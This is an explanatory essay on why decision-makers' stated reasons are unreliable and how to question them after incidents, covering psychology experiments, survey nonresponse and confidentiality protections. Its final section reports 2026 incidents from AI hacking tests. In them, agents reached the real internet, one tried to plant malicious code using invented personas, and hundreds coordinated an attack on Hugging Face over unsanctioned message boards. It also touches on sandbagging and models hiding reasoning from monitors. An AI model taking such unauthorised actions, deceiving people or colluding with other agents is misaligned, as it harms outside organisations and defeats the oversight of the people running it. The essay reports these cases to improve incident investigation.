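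In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers expected this pair to make the students more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

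Some of those answers were probably right. If 10% of students gave the expected word without a hint and 20% gave it with one, about half of those who gave it after a hint would have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people in their studies may often have named a more important cause than the hidden one, and that the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accepted that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

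A third experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, tested where such explanations come from. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each detail had affected each rating. The researchers measured the actual effects by comparing readers who had seen a detail with readers who had not. People who had not seen the file also guessed how such details would affect their own judgements. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

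| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with actual effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders guessed those effects just as well (0.98). On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that readers and outsiders drew on the same beliefs about what impresses people. They proposed that a person's account should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the general circumstances.

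### When an answer is likely to be accurate

In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and objected to the comparison with outsiders. The objection to the comparison is a good one, because a reader who agrees with an outsider was not necessarily guessing too. If she correctly remembers that the applicant's academic record impressed her, an outsider will probably guess the same thing. The correlations in the table also compare group averages across only five details, which could hide individual readers who knew their own reasons well.

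*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stockings experiment, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of making it. On this view, a shopper might know exactly how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had influenced her. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help investigators much, because they want to know the causes as well.

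*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out when people's reports are reliable. People can report what they were paying attention to, especially if the question is about a particular occasion and comes while the information is still in short-term memory, which may be only a few seconds. After that, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and what they retrieve depends on the question. If they never paid attention to something, they can only infer it.

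Many of the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review failed these conditions. In one, an experimenter told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they thought that was. They couldn't answer from memory, because they had not been comparing themselves with an average at the time. People did far better in a card-sorting experiment in which they stated their rule as they sorted. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, they were deliberately following a rule, which is much easier to report than a hunch.

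The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and that they can often describe intermediate steps in their thinking. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that these were the things they expected people to report well. The refund manager can therefore probably say that she saw the failed test and thought of last month's false alarms. She is much less able to say whether that thought made her approve the launch.

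An investigator who interviews a decision-maker a week after the decision has missed the best time to ask, by Ericsson and Simon's standard. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget the details and rely on general beliefs about why people do such things.

### Defending a choice they had not made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 choices, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

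People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who reported a switch afterwards, the figure was at most 26%. Even when people had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they immediately noticed at most 27% of the switches. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

When people were shown a face they had not chosen, some explained their choice by praising a feature that only that face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found that they did not differ from the others in emotion, detail or certainty. An interviewer should therefore not take a fluent, confident explanation as a sign that the reason is real.

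Petter Johansson told BPS, the British Psychological Society, that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the effect was real and that participants had not simply been afraid to mention the switch. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half.

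The choices in these experiments were trivial. A manager who had approved a launch would notice if someone handed her a form on which she had rejected it. The experiments are still relevant to her because they show how easily people produce a reason on request.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that the problem was partly how people were asked. They repeated the experiment with 30 students and planned three switches for each, but ended the session as soon as a student openly noticed one. For two of the planned switches, the interviewer asked the student to look at the photograph and explain the choice, as Johansson and colleagues had done. For the other, he returned the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the student back through a choice that had typically taken about three seconds.

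The interviewer asked the student to picture the two faces again and recall the sound of his voice. He then asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how the student knew the choice was made. He never asked "why", because people tend to respond to that question by justifying themselves. Students detected 20 of 25 switches (80%) after this guidance, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without it.

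The 80% includes students who mentioned the switch only during later questioning, in some cases after the researchers had explained the trick. The difference is still large if we count only the switches students noticed as soon as they turned the photograph over, which were 8 of 25 (32%) with guidance and 5 of 48 (10%) without. Another weakness is that the interviewer knew which photographs he had switched. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that he never suggested anything about the faces, and that others can check this in the recordings.

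Petitmengin and colleagues also concluded that the students' descriptions of how they had chosen were reliable, which goes further than the evidence. Remembering a face is different from knowing why one preferred it. A shopper could remember all four pairs of stockings perfectly and still not know that position had affected her choice. They suggest recording eye movements as a partial check, to see whether people who say they looked at the left-hand photograph first really did. So far, the experiment mainly shows that patient questions about a particular moment can recover facts that asking "why did you choose it?" does not.

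### Honest mistakes, flattering accounts and concealment

Suppose the refund manager says she approved the launch because she thought the test was wrong again, but this was not her reason. Her answer may be a rationalisation, if she approved the launch out of habit and only later settled on the earlier false alarms as her explanation. Or it may reflect self-serving attribution, the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame circumstances for failures. In that case she may believe her answer, partly because it blames the test. She may also know that she never read the result and be concealing it.

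These explanations can overlap. Petitmengin and colleagues note that people's justifications often help them impress others or protect their self-esteem, usually without their noticing. A flattering reason may also be true, so an investigator can't dismiss it just because it suits the person giving it.

The best evidence of concealment is a record showing that the person knew something different. If the manager had messaged a colleague at 16:09 that she had no time to open the file and was approving it anyway, her later story about false alarms would be hard to explain as an honest mistake. Without such a record, an investigator could check whether her account changes when she has less to lose by telling the truth.

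Self-serving attribution is easier to detect in a group than in one person. Suppose several managers approved launches after failed tests, and only some of the launches went badly. If the managers whose launches went badly blame the test, while the others credit their own judgement, the outcomes have probably shaped their explanations. To make this comparison, investigators have to question people about near misses and uneventful launches as well as failures.

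The most telling evidence that people make sincere errors about their reasons comes from situations in which lying would be pointless. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. One or two weeks later, the students discussed the issue in small groups, where a student working for the researchers argued against the others' view. Many changed their minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and reminded them that their answers would be checked. The students still remembered opinions much closer to their new ones, and none reported that the discussion had changed their position. A team's discussions after an incident could likewise change what its members remember having thought, without their noticing.

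In many real cases, investigators will have no record that distinguishes an honest mistake from a lie. They can then report that the stated reason is unconfirmed without accusing anyone of inventing it.

### Asking about cues and options instead of "why"

The Critical Decision Method avoids some of these problems by focusing on what a person saw, expected and considered at each point. Klein and MacGregor based it on a theory that experienced people under time pressure seldom compare options. In this theory, people recognise a situation as typical and consider the usual response. If they see that it won't work, they adapt it or move on to the next.

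In one of their examples, a fire commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of a harness and realised it would not work, rejected a second piece of equipment, and then thought through a ladder belt and used it. He never compared the strengths of all three. If an interviewer asked him why the ladder belt was the best of the three, he could probably give a sensible answer, but it would describe a comparison he never made.

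With the refund manager, the interview might go like this:

1. **Choosing the decision.** The interviewer picks the approval at 16:10 on Tuesday.
2. **The uninterrupted account.** The manager tells the story in her own way. She says that the test failed, that it had been wrong before and that she approved the launch.
3. **The timeline.** She and the interviewer put events in order, using the times in the log. She now remembers that a colleague phoned at about 16:05 to ask whether the launch was still on.
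4. **Questions about each point.** The interviewer asks what she saw, what she took it to mean, what she expected to happen, whether it reminded her of anything and what else she could have done. She says that the summary page showed only the word "failed", that she thought of the false alarms, and that a repeat test would have taken until Wednesday.
5. **Hypothetical questions.** The interviewer asks what a less experienced manager might have done, and whether she would have repeated the test if it had taken ten minutes.

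Her first account contained one reason that was hard to check. By the end, she has also mentioned a phone call, the layout of a page and the length of a repeat test, all of which investigators can check. If the page does hide the number of forbidden refunds, the company can fix it without first settling why she approved the launch. Her answers in the last step deserve less weight because, as Ericsson and Simon point out, people can't answer hypothetical questions from memory, since the imagined situation never happened.

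There is little evidence that the method gives accurate accounts. Klein and MacGregor wrote that memory for critical incidents appeared quite good even after a year or more, but they based this on an impression from their interviews, not a test. They noted that people had thought about and discussed these incidents in the meantime. That could make a story more consistent without making it more accurate, as the students who misremembered the Challenger news showed. Klein and MacGregor also varied their questions with the time available and the sponsor's needs, and they described their analysis of decision points as largely inferential, so two interviewers could reach different conclusions about the same decision.

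The method may also suit some decisions better than others. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents it as a way to study tasks with high time pressure and changing conditions. An executive who spent three weeks on a launch decision may really have compared several options, so an interviewer should ask about that comparison.

Nisbett and Wilson's objection also still applies in part. A commander who says he judged how hot the fire was from the colour of the smoke may be remembering what he noticed, or he may be repeating what every commander learns about smoke. Nisbett and Wilson suggested a similar explanation for why stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could at least partly describe how they weighed evidence.

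An investigator can adapt their comparison with outsiders by asking a colleague who had no part in the approval to guess the refund manager's reasons. The colleague might well guess that she distrusted the test, but probably wouldn't guess the phone call at 16:05. Details that an outsider could not have supplied are better evidence that she is remembering the occasion, unless she learned them afterwards from the log or from other people.

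### What a stated reason is still good for

Nobody can now establish whether Kaluza accepted the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon because he believed in the bladder effect. His account to BP's interviewers is much better evidence that the explanation was circulating on the rig and that he thought it a respectable one to give his employer. Both facts are useful for prevention, because a drilling company can teach its crews that the effect does not exist, whatever Kaluza's real reason was.

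If thirty of forty engineers say in a survey that they ignored a warning because it was usually wrong, some of them may be mistaken about their own motives. But the company still learns that its engineers know about the false alarms and consider them an acceptable reason to ignore a warning.

Investigators usually need to compare many decisions to establish a cause. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position because they watched dozens of people choose, and no single shopper could have told them about it. A company could similarly compare how often managers approve failed tests just before a deadline and when they have time to spare.

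Such comparisons matter most for influences that people tend to overlook. Nisbett and Wilson list several, including the order in which people see things, the setting, and events that did not happen. They also cite experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Latané and Darley asked participants about this in every way they could think of, and the participants kept denying that the bystanders had influenced them.

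A manager may approve a launch partly because two colleagues had already signed or nobody had objected, but she is unlikely to give that as her reason. She can still say who had signed and whether anyone had objected, and researchers can look for these influences across many approvals.

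## Who answers, and what makes them candid?

Researchers can compare many approvals only if the managers who gave them are willing to talk. After an incident, some managers don't reply, and others leave out whatever could hurt them. Researchers can work out how large an error the missing replies could cause. Candour is harder to measure, and it depends largely on what people think will happen to them if they tell the truth.

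### What a response rate leaves out

A survey with many missing replies can be accurate, and one with few can be wrong. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give the approximate error in an average as a product of two numbers:

bias = share not responding × (average among responders − average among nonresponders)

Suppose a company asks 40 engineers whether they distrusted a test. Of the 24 who answer, 6 (25%) say yes. Of the 16 who don't answer, 12 (75%) also distrusted it. The true share is 18 out of 40, or 45%, so the survey result is 20 points too low. This error equals the share who didn't answer times the difference between the two groups, or 0.4 × (25 − 75) = −20. If the silent engineers had distrusted the test at the same rate as those who answered, the survey would have been accurate with the same response rate.

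In an example from Groves and Couper, people who answer a survey spend an average of $201 on clothes in three months. If 95% respond and the rest spend an average of $501, the survey's estimate is $15 too low. If only 60% respond but the rest spend an average of $228, the estimate is $10.80 too low.

Nonresponse can also distort comparisons between groups. If senior engineers respond less often than junior ones, a difference between the two groups' answers may partly reflect who replied.

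Researchers rarely know what people who didn't respond would have said, but they can calculate the lowest and highest possible results. Suppose 33% of people respond, about the same share as in Shiller's survey of investors, and 20% of those who respond say yes. Those yes answers come from 6.6% of everyone asked (0.33 × 0.20). The true share is therefore between 6.6%, if everyone else would have said no, and 73.6% (6.6% + 67%), if everyone else would have said yes.

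Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that the width of this range equals the share not responding, so mailing more questionnaires does not narrow it. They discuss a New York Times/Siena College poll from summer 2024, for which pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 answered. The published margin of error was 2.8 points. Dominitz and Manski's formula, which allows for the worst case among the people who didn't answer, gives about 49 points. That figure is an upper limit, and election polls are seldom anywhere near that wrong.

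The range is much more useful when the group is small and nearly everyone replies. If 36 of the 40 engineers answer and 9 say yes, the true number is between 9 and 13.

### Is a low response rate usually a bad sign?

In ordinary surveys, the response rate is a poor guide to nonresponse bias. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, combined 59 studies designed to measure this bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes the correlation they found between nonresponse rates and bias as very small. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018), in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?*, analysed 69 articles and found that surveys with higher response rates represented their populations better, but the response rate explained only about 8% of the variation on one measure of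 representativeness and 2% on another.

In *Against All Odds*, Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025) examined 776 European surveys from a period when response rates fell, and found no accompanying rise in bias. They measured bias by whether the surveys reached the right balance of men and women, so their finding is weak evidence about surveys that ask who ignored a warning.

People sometimes decide whether to answer a survey for reasons connected with its topic. The National Research Council gives the example of volunteering. Volunteers are also more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates overstate how common volunteering is. Weighting the answers by age or sex doesn't solve this, because volunteers are more willing to respond within each group. After an incident, blame probably makes the people who made the disputed choices the least likely to reply.

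A Norwegian survey shows how hard such errors are to correct. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, used a national survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown that offered people randomly chosen payments for taking part. The researchers could look up everyone in official registers, including those who hadn't answered. People who answered and people who didn't had substantially different circumstances at work, and adjusting for a long list of known characteristics hardly helped. Higher payments brought in more people but made the bias worse.

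Dutz and colleagues found signs that some nonresponders had seen the invitation and declined, while others had never seen it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. An investigator should therefore record, where possible, why each person is missing and not just how many are.

### Who stays silent after a failure

The people most exposed to blame, like the two supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon, have the strongest reasons to say nothing. Lawyers commonly advise anyone who may face charges or a lawsuit not to discuss the event, and they are unlikely to change that advice because a researcher says a survey is for learning. Senior people also tend to answer surveys less often than their staff, which is a problem when they made the important decision.

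A survey sent to current staff addresses never reaches people who have left. They may have resigned over the incident, lost their jobs because of it or worked for a contractor whose contract has ended. Some would have been the harshest critics, since they no longer depend on the organisation. Without their answers, a team could look more confident than it was. Silence from those who pushed for a launch could make it look less confident, but the two errors may not cancel out.

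Some people answer only some of the questions. Borg, in *Attitudes of demographic item non‐respondents in employee surveys*, found that staff who skip questions about their own background are more worried about their skills becoming obsolete and more likely to feel that employees have too little say. If they don't state their department, their answers count towards the company's results but not the department's, so managers see overly optimistic results for their own units.

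One remedy is to follow up with a few nonresponders. In the clothing example, Groves and Couper calculate that following up with only seven people could reveal the bias when 40% of people don't respond and those people spend far more than the rest. This works only if those seven agree to answer, and someone following legal advice to stay silent won't. In that case, an investigator could use records to see who is missing. If the approval log shows that most of the managers who approved failed tests didn't reply, the investigator can learn little from the other answers about why people approve failed tests.

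### Four kinds of protection

Organisations can make it safer to answer in several ways, often in combination.

| Protection | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody can trace an answer to a person | Investigators can't ask follow-up questions or check the answer against that person's records; in a small team, the details may still identify someone |
| Confidentiality | The holder knows who answered but promises not to tell | A court or a freedom of information request may override the promise |
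| Immunity from penalty | The authority won't punish people on the basis of their own reports | It may still punish them on other evidence, and an employer may not be bound by the promise |
| Legal privilege for safety reviews | The law keeps detailed findings out of court and the press | Staff who could learn from the findings may not see them either |

The best evidence that protection matters comes from cases where it failed. In 1997, Denmark's aviation authority had to disclose incident reports from pilots and others under the freedom of information act. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

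Dutch air traffic controllers reacted similarly to a prosecution. In 1998, an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. The authorities prosecuted three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in FlightGlobal that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports, so prosecution apparently deterred them from reporting even without a penalty.

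It is harder to show how much a new protection adds. In August 2001, Denmark made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports and barred prosecutions based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of more than 75% in flight reports over the next two years. But the same law made reporting compulsory, which may explain some of the increase. The law may also mostly have restored trust that the 1997 disclosures had destroyed. If the number of reports had stayed at its 1998 level until the law changed, a 75% increase would have brought it to just under 90% of the 1996 figure.

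Dekker and Laursen write that every system that has moved to confidentiality shows a huge increase in reports, and that reports fall sharply, or even stop, when courts threaten to expose the people who made them. NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recommends confidentiality and protection from penalties as the way to learn why people did what they did. This is plausible, though it is the view of people who run such a system. But the Danish and Dutch figures measure how many reports people made, not whether they gave their reasons. A controller could report an aircraft on the runway and leave out that he had been distracted.

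In 1991, Wu and colleagues surveyed junior doctors anonymously, and many described mistakes they had not discussed with the senior physician responsible. This is slight evidence that anonymity makes people more candid. Wu and colleagues didn't ask a similar group to sign their names, so we can't tell how much of the candor was due to anonymity and how much to being asked.

### What hospital reviewers think of privilege

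South Australian law keeps the detailed reports of some hospital reviews from courts, the media and the hospital's own clinicians and managers. For *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?*, Willis, Jones and colleagues (2023) held three group discussions with people who had carried out such reviews in Adelaide. Eight of the 27 team members from ten reviews took part. The researchers had excluded one person who no longer worked there.

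Many of the eight believed privilege made staff more willing to talk about what had happened. One said professionals in particular don't disclose things honestly unless they have protection. Others were uneasy about the secrecy, and one worried that the public could accuse hospitals of "closing ranks". Several wanted to share lessons with other hospitals, which is hard when they can't share the details. One felt they kept seeing the same problems.

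These opinions come from people who asked the questions, not from the staff who had to answer them. The study didn't compare these reviews with ones held without privilege, and one of the two interviewers in each discussion was a trained facilitator of such reviews, which may have discouraged criticism. The study is better evidence of how the interviews felt. Participants described staff who broke down in tears or lost sleep beforehand, and some who still didn't fully understand the process. Even some reviewers were unclear about the privilege and why it existed. Privilege gives staff no reason to be more open if they don't know that the law protects what they say.

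Schwarcz and colleagues found that when lawyers use attorney-client privilege to protect a company after a computer break-in, there may be no final report. A law that protects safety reviews at least lets investigators write a full account, though few people may read it.

### Letting chance hide the answer

Respondents have to trust a promise of confidentiality. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method in which even the interviewer can't tell what a person's answer means.

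Suppose a company wants to know how many of 50 managers have approved a launch they thought unsafe. Each manager privately spins a spinner that lands on "I have approved a launch I thought unsafe" with probability 0.7, and otherwise on "I have never approved a launch I thought unsafe." The manager then answers yes or no to whether the statement is true, without revealing which one came up.

If π is the true share of managers who have approved such a launch, the expected share of yes answers is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π), or 0.3 + 0.4π. If 21 of the 50 managers (42%) say yes, the company estimates that π is (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.4 = 0.30, and a manager who said yes has a 50% chance of having approved one.

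This method makes the estimate much less precise. The standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 50) / 0.4, or about 17 percentage points, compared with about 6 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. A 95% range would run from zero to roughly 64%. Even if the 50 are all the managers the company has, the error is barely smaller, because nearly all of it comes from the spinner. To reduce the standard error to 5 points, the company would need about 600 people. The method therefore suits a large workforce or a whole industry, not the team behind one decision. It also produces only yes or no answers, so it can show how common a choice was but not why anyone made it.

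It also doesn't make everyone honest. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that Warner's method and many of its variants don't fully remove evasive answers. The spinner may require a manager who has done nothing wrong to say yes, and some people are reluctant to give an answer that looks like a confession.

Researchers have checked such methods against known facts. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) cites a study by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro in which randomised response came closer to the truth than two other indirect methods. In the crosswise model, a later variant, neither answer looks like a confession. It pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as being born in January or February, and people say only whether their two answers are the same or different. But Höglinger and Diekmann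 found that earlier checks of this variant had ignored false positives, cases in which the method counts innocent people as guilty. People who misunderstand the instructions and answer at random push the estimate towards 50%, which can make a rare offence look common.

### Candour and accountability

Protection that makes people more willing to explain themselves can also make it harder to hold them accountable. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine US industries for lessons that could apply to AI. They write that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two often call for opposite designs. People won't volunteer reports to a regulator that may fine them for what they admit. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems for each purpose may be necessary.

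The best argument for protecting candour is that punishing people for their answers mostly stops them from answering. When Denmark opened its incident reports to the public, people stopped writing them. A prosecutor who can't use a protected interview has often lost nothing, since the witness would otherwise have stayed silent, and that silence would have deprived the next crew or patient of a warning.

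However, the people harmed by a failure have a claim to know who made which decisions. An organisation can also use secrecy to protect business interests rather than the people who spoke, as NASA did at first with its pilot survey. Penalties may also deter recklessness. If a manager knows she can explain a dangerous shortcut later without being punished, she has less reason to avoid it.

Protecting what people say while leaving the records open resolves much of this conflict. If the refund manager says in a protected interview that she never read the test result, her employer can't use that admission, but it can still discipline her for approving a launch after a failed test, because the log shows that she did. The FAA's rules for pilots' reports work similarly.

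It is hard to decide whether to protect an admission when it is the only evidence of serious wrongdoing. ASRS does not protect reports of crimes and accidents. This limit is easy to defend, but like the FAA's rule on deliberate violations, it discourages people whose reasons investigators may most need to hear. The case for accountability is also stronger for a chief executive than for a technician, because the executive had more power to prevent the harm. A survey can promise to protect both people's answers without excusing the executive from testifying in public.

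## Have the people behind AI decisions been asked after incidents?

Since 2025, investigators of AI incidents and risks have questioned some of the staff involved, but mostly about what the AI systems did. In the published accounts, the people who approved a test or chose its safeguards usually appear only as "we" or under their company's name. None of the investigations described below published a survey of these decision-makers.

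In the most serious incidents, which became known in the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while being tested on their hacking skills.

### The judgment AISI did not revisit

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents meant to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network had been acting on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

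AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the model makers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. It says it had not expected agents to use the internet against real people, and had not thought it clear that models with safety training needed an instruction not to. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced."

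AISI doesn't explain why. Perhaps nobody was responsible for reviewing the decision, or someone did review it and kept the internet access to make the tests realistic, or staff may have had doubts but kept quiet to avoid delaying the tests. AISI now plans to make staff justify internet access instead of granting it by default. That should help if nobody had been reviewing the decision, but less if a reviewer had been overconfident, because the same reviewer could write an equally confident justification.

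AISI also says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Someone presumably decided to treat the hacking tests differently, and asking that person would probably reveal more about why than reading any transcript of an agent's run. If staff recorded their reasons in writing at the time, what they remember now could be checked against that record.

AISI investigated by running automated scans of the transcripts and having experts read them. Its report does not mention interviews with the staff who had set up or approved the tests, though colleagues probably talked to them informally. A longer technical report gives more detail on the agents' actions. AISI said it planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that the two were still working out the review's scope.

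Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the incident revealed about the model. According to the assessment, open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack again in 83% of replays when Anthropic restarted it from one point in the transcript. Investigators can't replay the decision to allow internet access, so they depend much more on records and on what people tell them.

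### Nine conversations at OpenAI

Earlier in July, agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On July 28, METR proposed independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, search training data and interview staff.

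METR hoped to uncover the agents' "motives". It proposed asking how an agent's reasoning had changed, which safeguards had been active and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. Staff could help answer all of these questions, but an investigator could also answer them without asking anyone why they had thought the safeguards were good enough.

METR and OpenAI agreed on an inquiry the next day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They describe the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

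The inquiry had seven agreed questions. Six covered the models themselves, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed. The inquiry's scope excluded whether the safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned remedies.

The investigators asked to meet people who were investigating the incident, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They asked about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put together the data. METR does not say whether any of the nine had helped to approve the tests.

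These conversations gave the investigators information they might not have learned from the transcripts of one week in July. Several researchers said the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed one another's requests.

The remark about message boards also raises the question of whether any staff had noticed the boards in May or only found out about them after the attack. This matters because of a decision OpenAI made just before the attack. On July 4, heavy use by agents caused an outage in an internal system that supplies software packages. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some evaluations and worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access. On July 6, it switched to a fresh copy of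 the system, which erased the agents' messages. On July 7, it approved restarting the experiments. By the next evening, agents were communicating through the new copy.

METR's report does not name the people who approved the restart or describe what they believed. They may have thought the repair had solved the problem, in which case OpenAI needs a better way to test repairs. If they didn't know that agents had been leaving one another messages, the security team needs to share more of what it finds. If they knew and thought the messages were harmless, neither change would have prevented the restart. The same kind of information is missing from the refund manager example, but this decision affected tens of thousands of agents.

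The narrow scope had some justification. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. METR had also argued that a limited first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, and it published its report within seven weeks of the attack. Still, interviewing the few people who approved the restart would have taken little work compared with reading the transcripts, and their memories were fading. OpenAI published its own report, but METR's investigators did not see it beforehand, and checking it was not part of their task.

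### Anthropic's incidents and its agreement with METR

Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

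The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic did its first review with a partner company, Irregular, which was also running its own investigation. Working together made sense because each company knew part of the set-up, but both also had a reason to prefer "misconfiguration" to an explanation that involved someone's carelessness.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find out what its models had done, then widened the search to roughly 481 million because the first scan had missed one of the incidents. A transcript can show that Claude's instructions ruled out internet access, but someone would have to ask the person who wrote those instructions whether they had checked the connection, relied on a colleague's word or copied the text from an earlier test.

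Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR that lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. Without it, an employee might worry about breaking a promise of secrecy to the company. But permission to share confidential information doesn't protect employees from blame, and an engineer who had forgotten to check the connection could still fear for her job.

As of November 23, 2026, METR's publications list contained no report on Anthropic's or AISI's incidents, but it included two reviews of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's document. A longer METR study from November was about the speed of Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed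 up its own development?*, this study is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

### Checking a company's answers with its staff

In 2025, METR tried a more systematic way of questioning a company, though not after an incident. Anthropic had written a report arguing that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked that argument.

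METR began with a written checklist of assumptions. One was that the model had never been seen deliberately doing badly on tests. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR also asked the company to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time METR published the review, it had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

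One interview is far too few to show that the answers were right, and an employee who volunteers may be more comfortable with the company's position than a colleague who stays silent. The design is still good because an employee who hasn't read the company's official answer can't repeat it, so agreement between their answers is stronger evidence than it would be after a joint meeting.

METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but METR would not have discovered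 it by accepting the checklist.

The questions were about facts, such as how Anthropic had trained the model, not why anyone had decided to release it. METR could use the same procedure after an incident by asking a company for its official reason for a decision and then interviewing people who had been present but had not read that reason.

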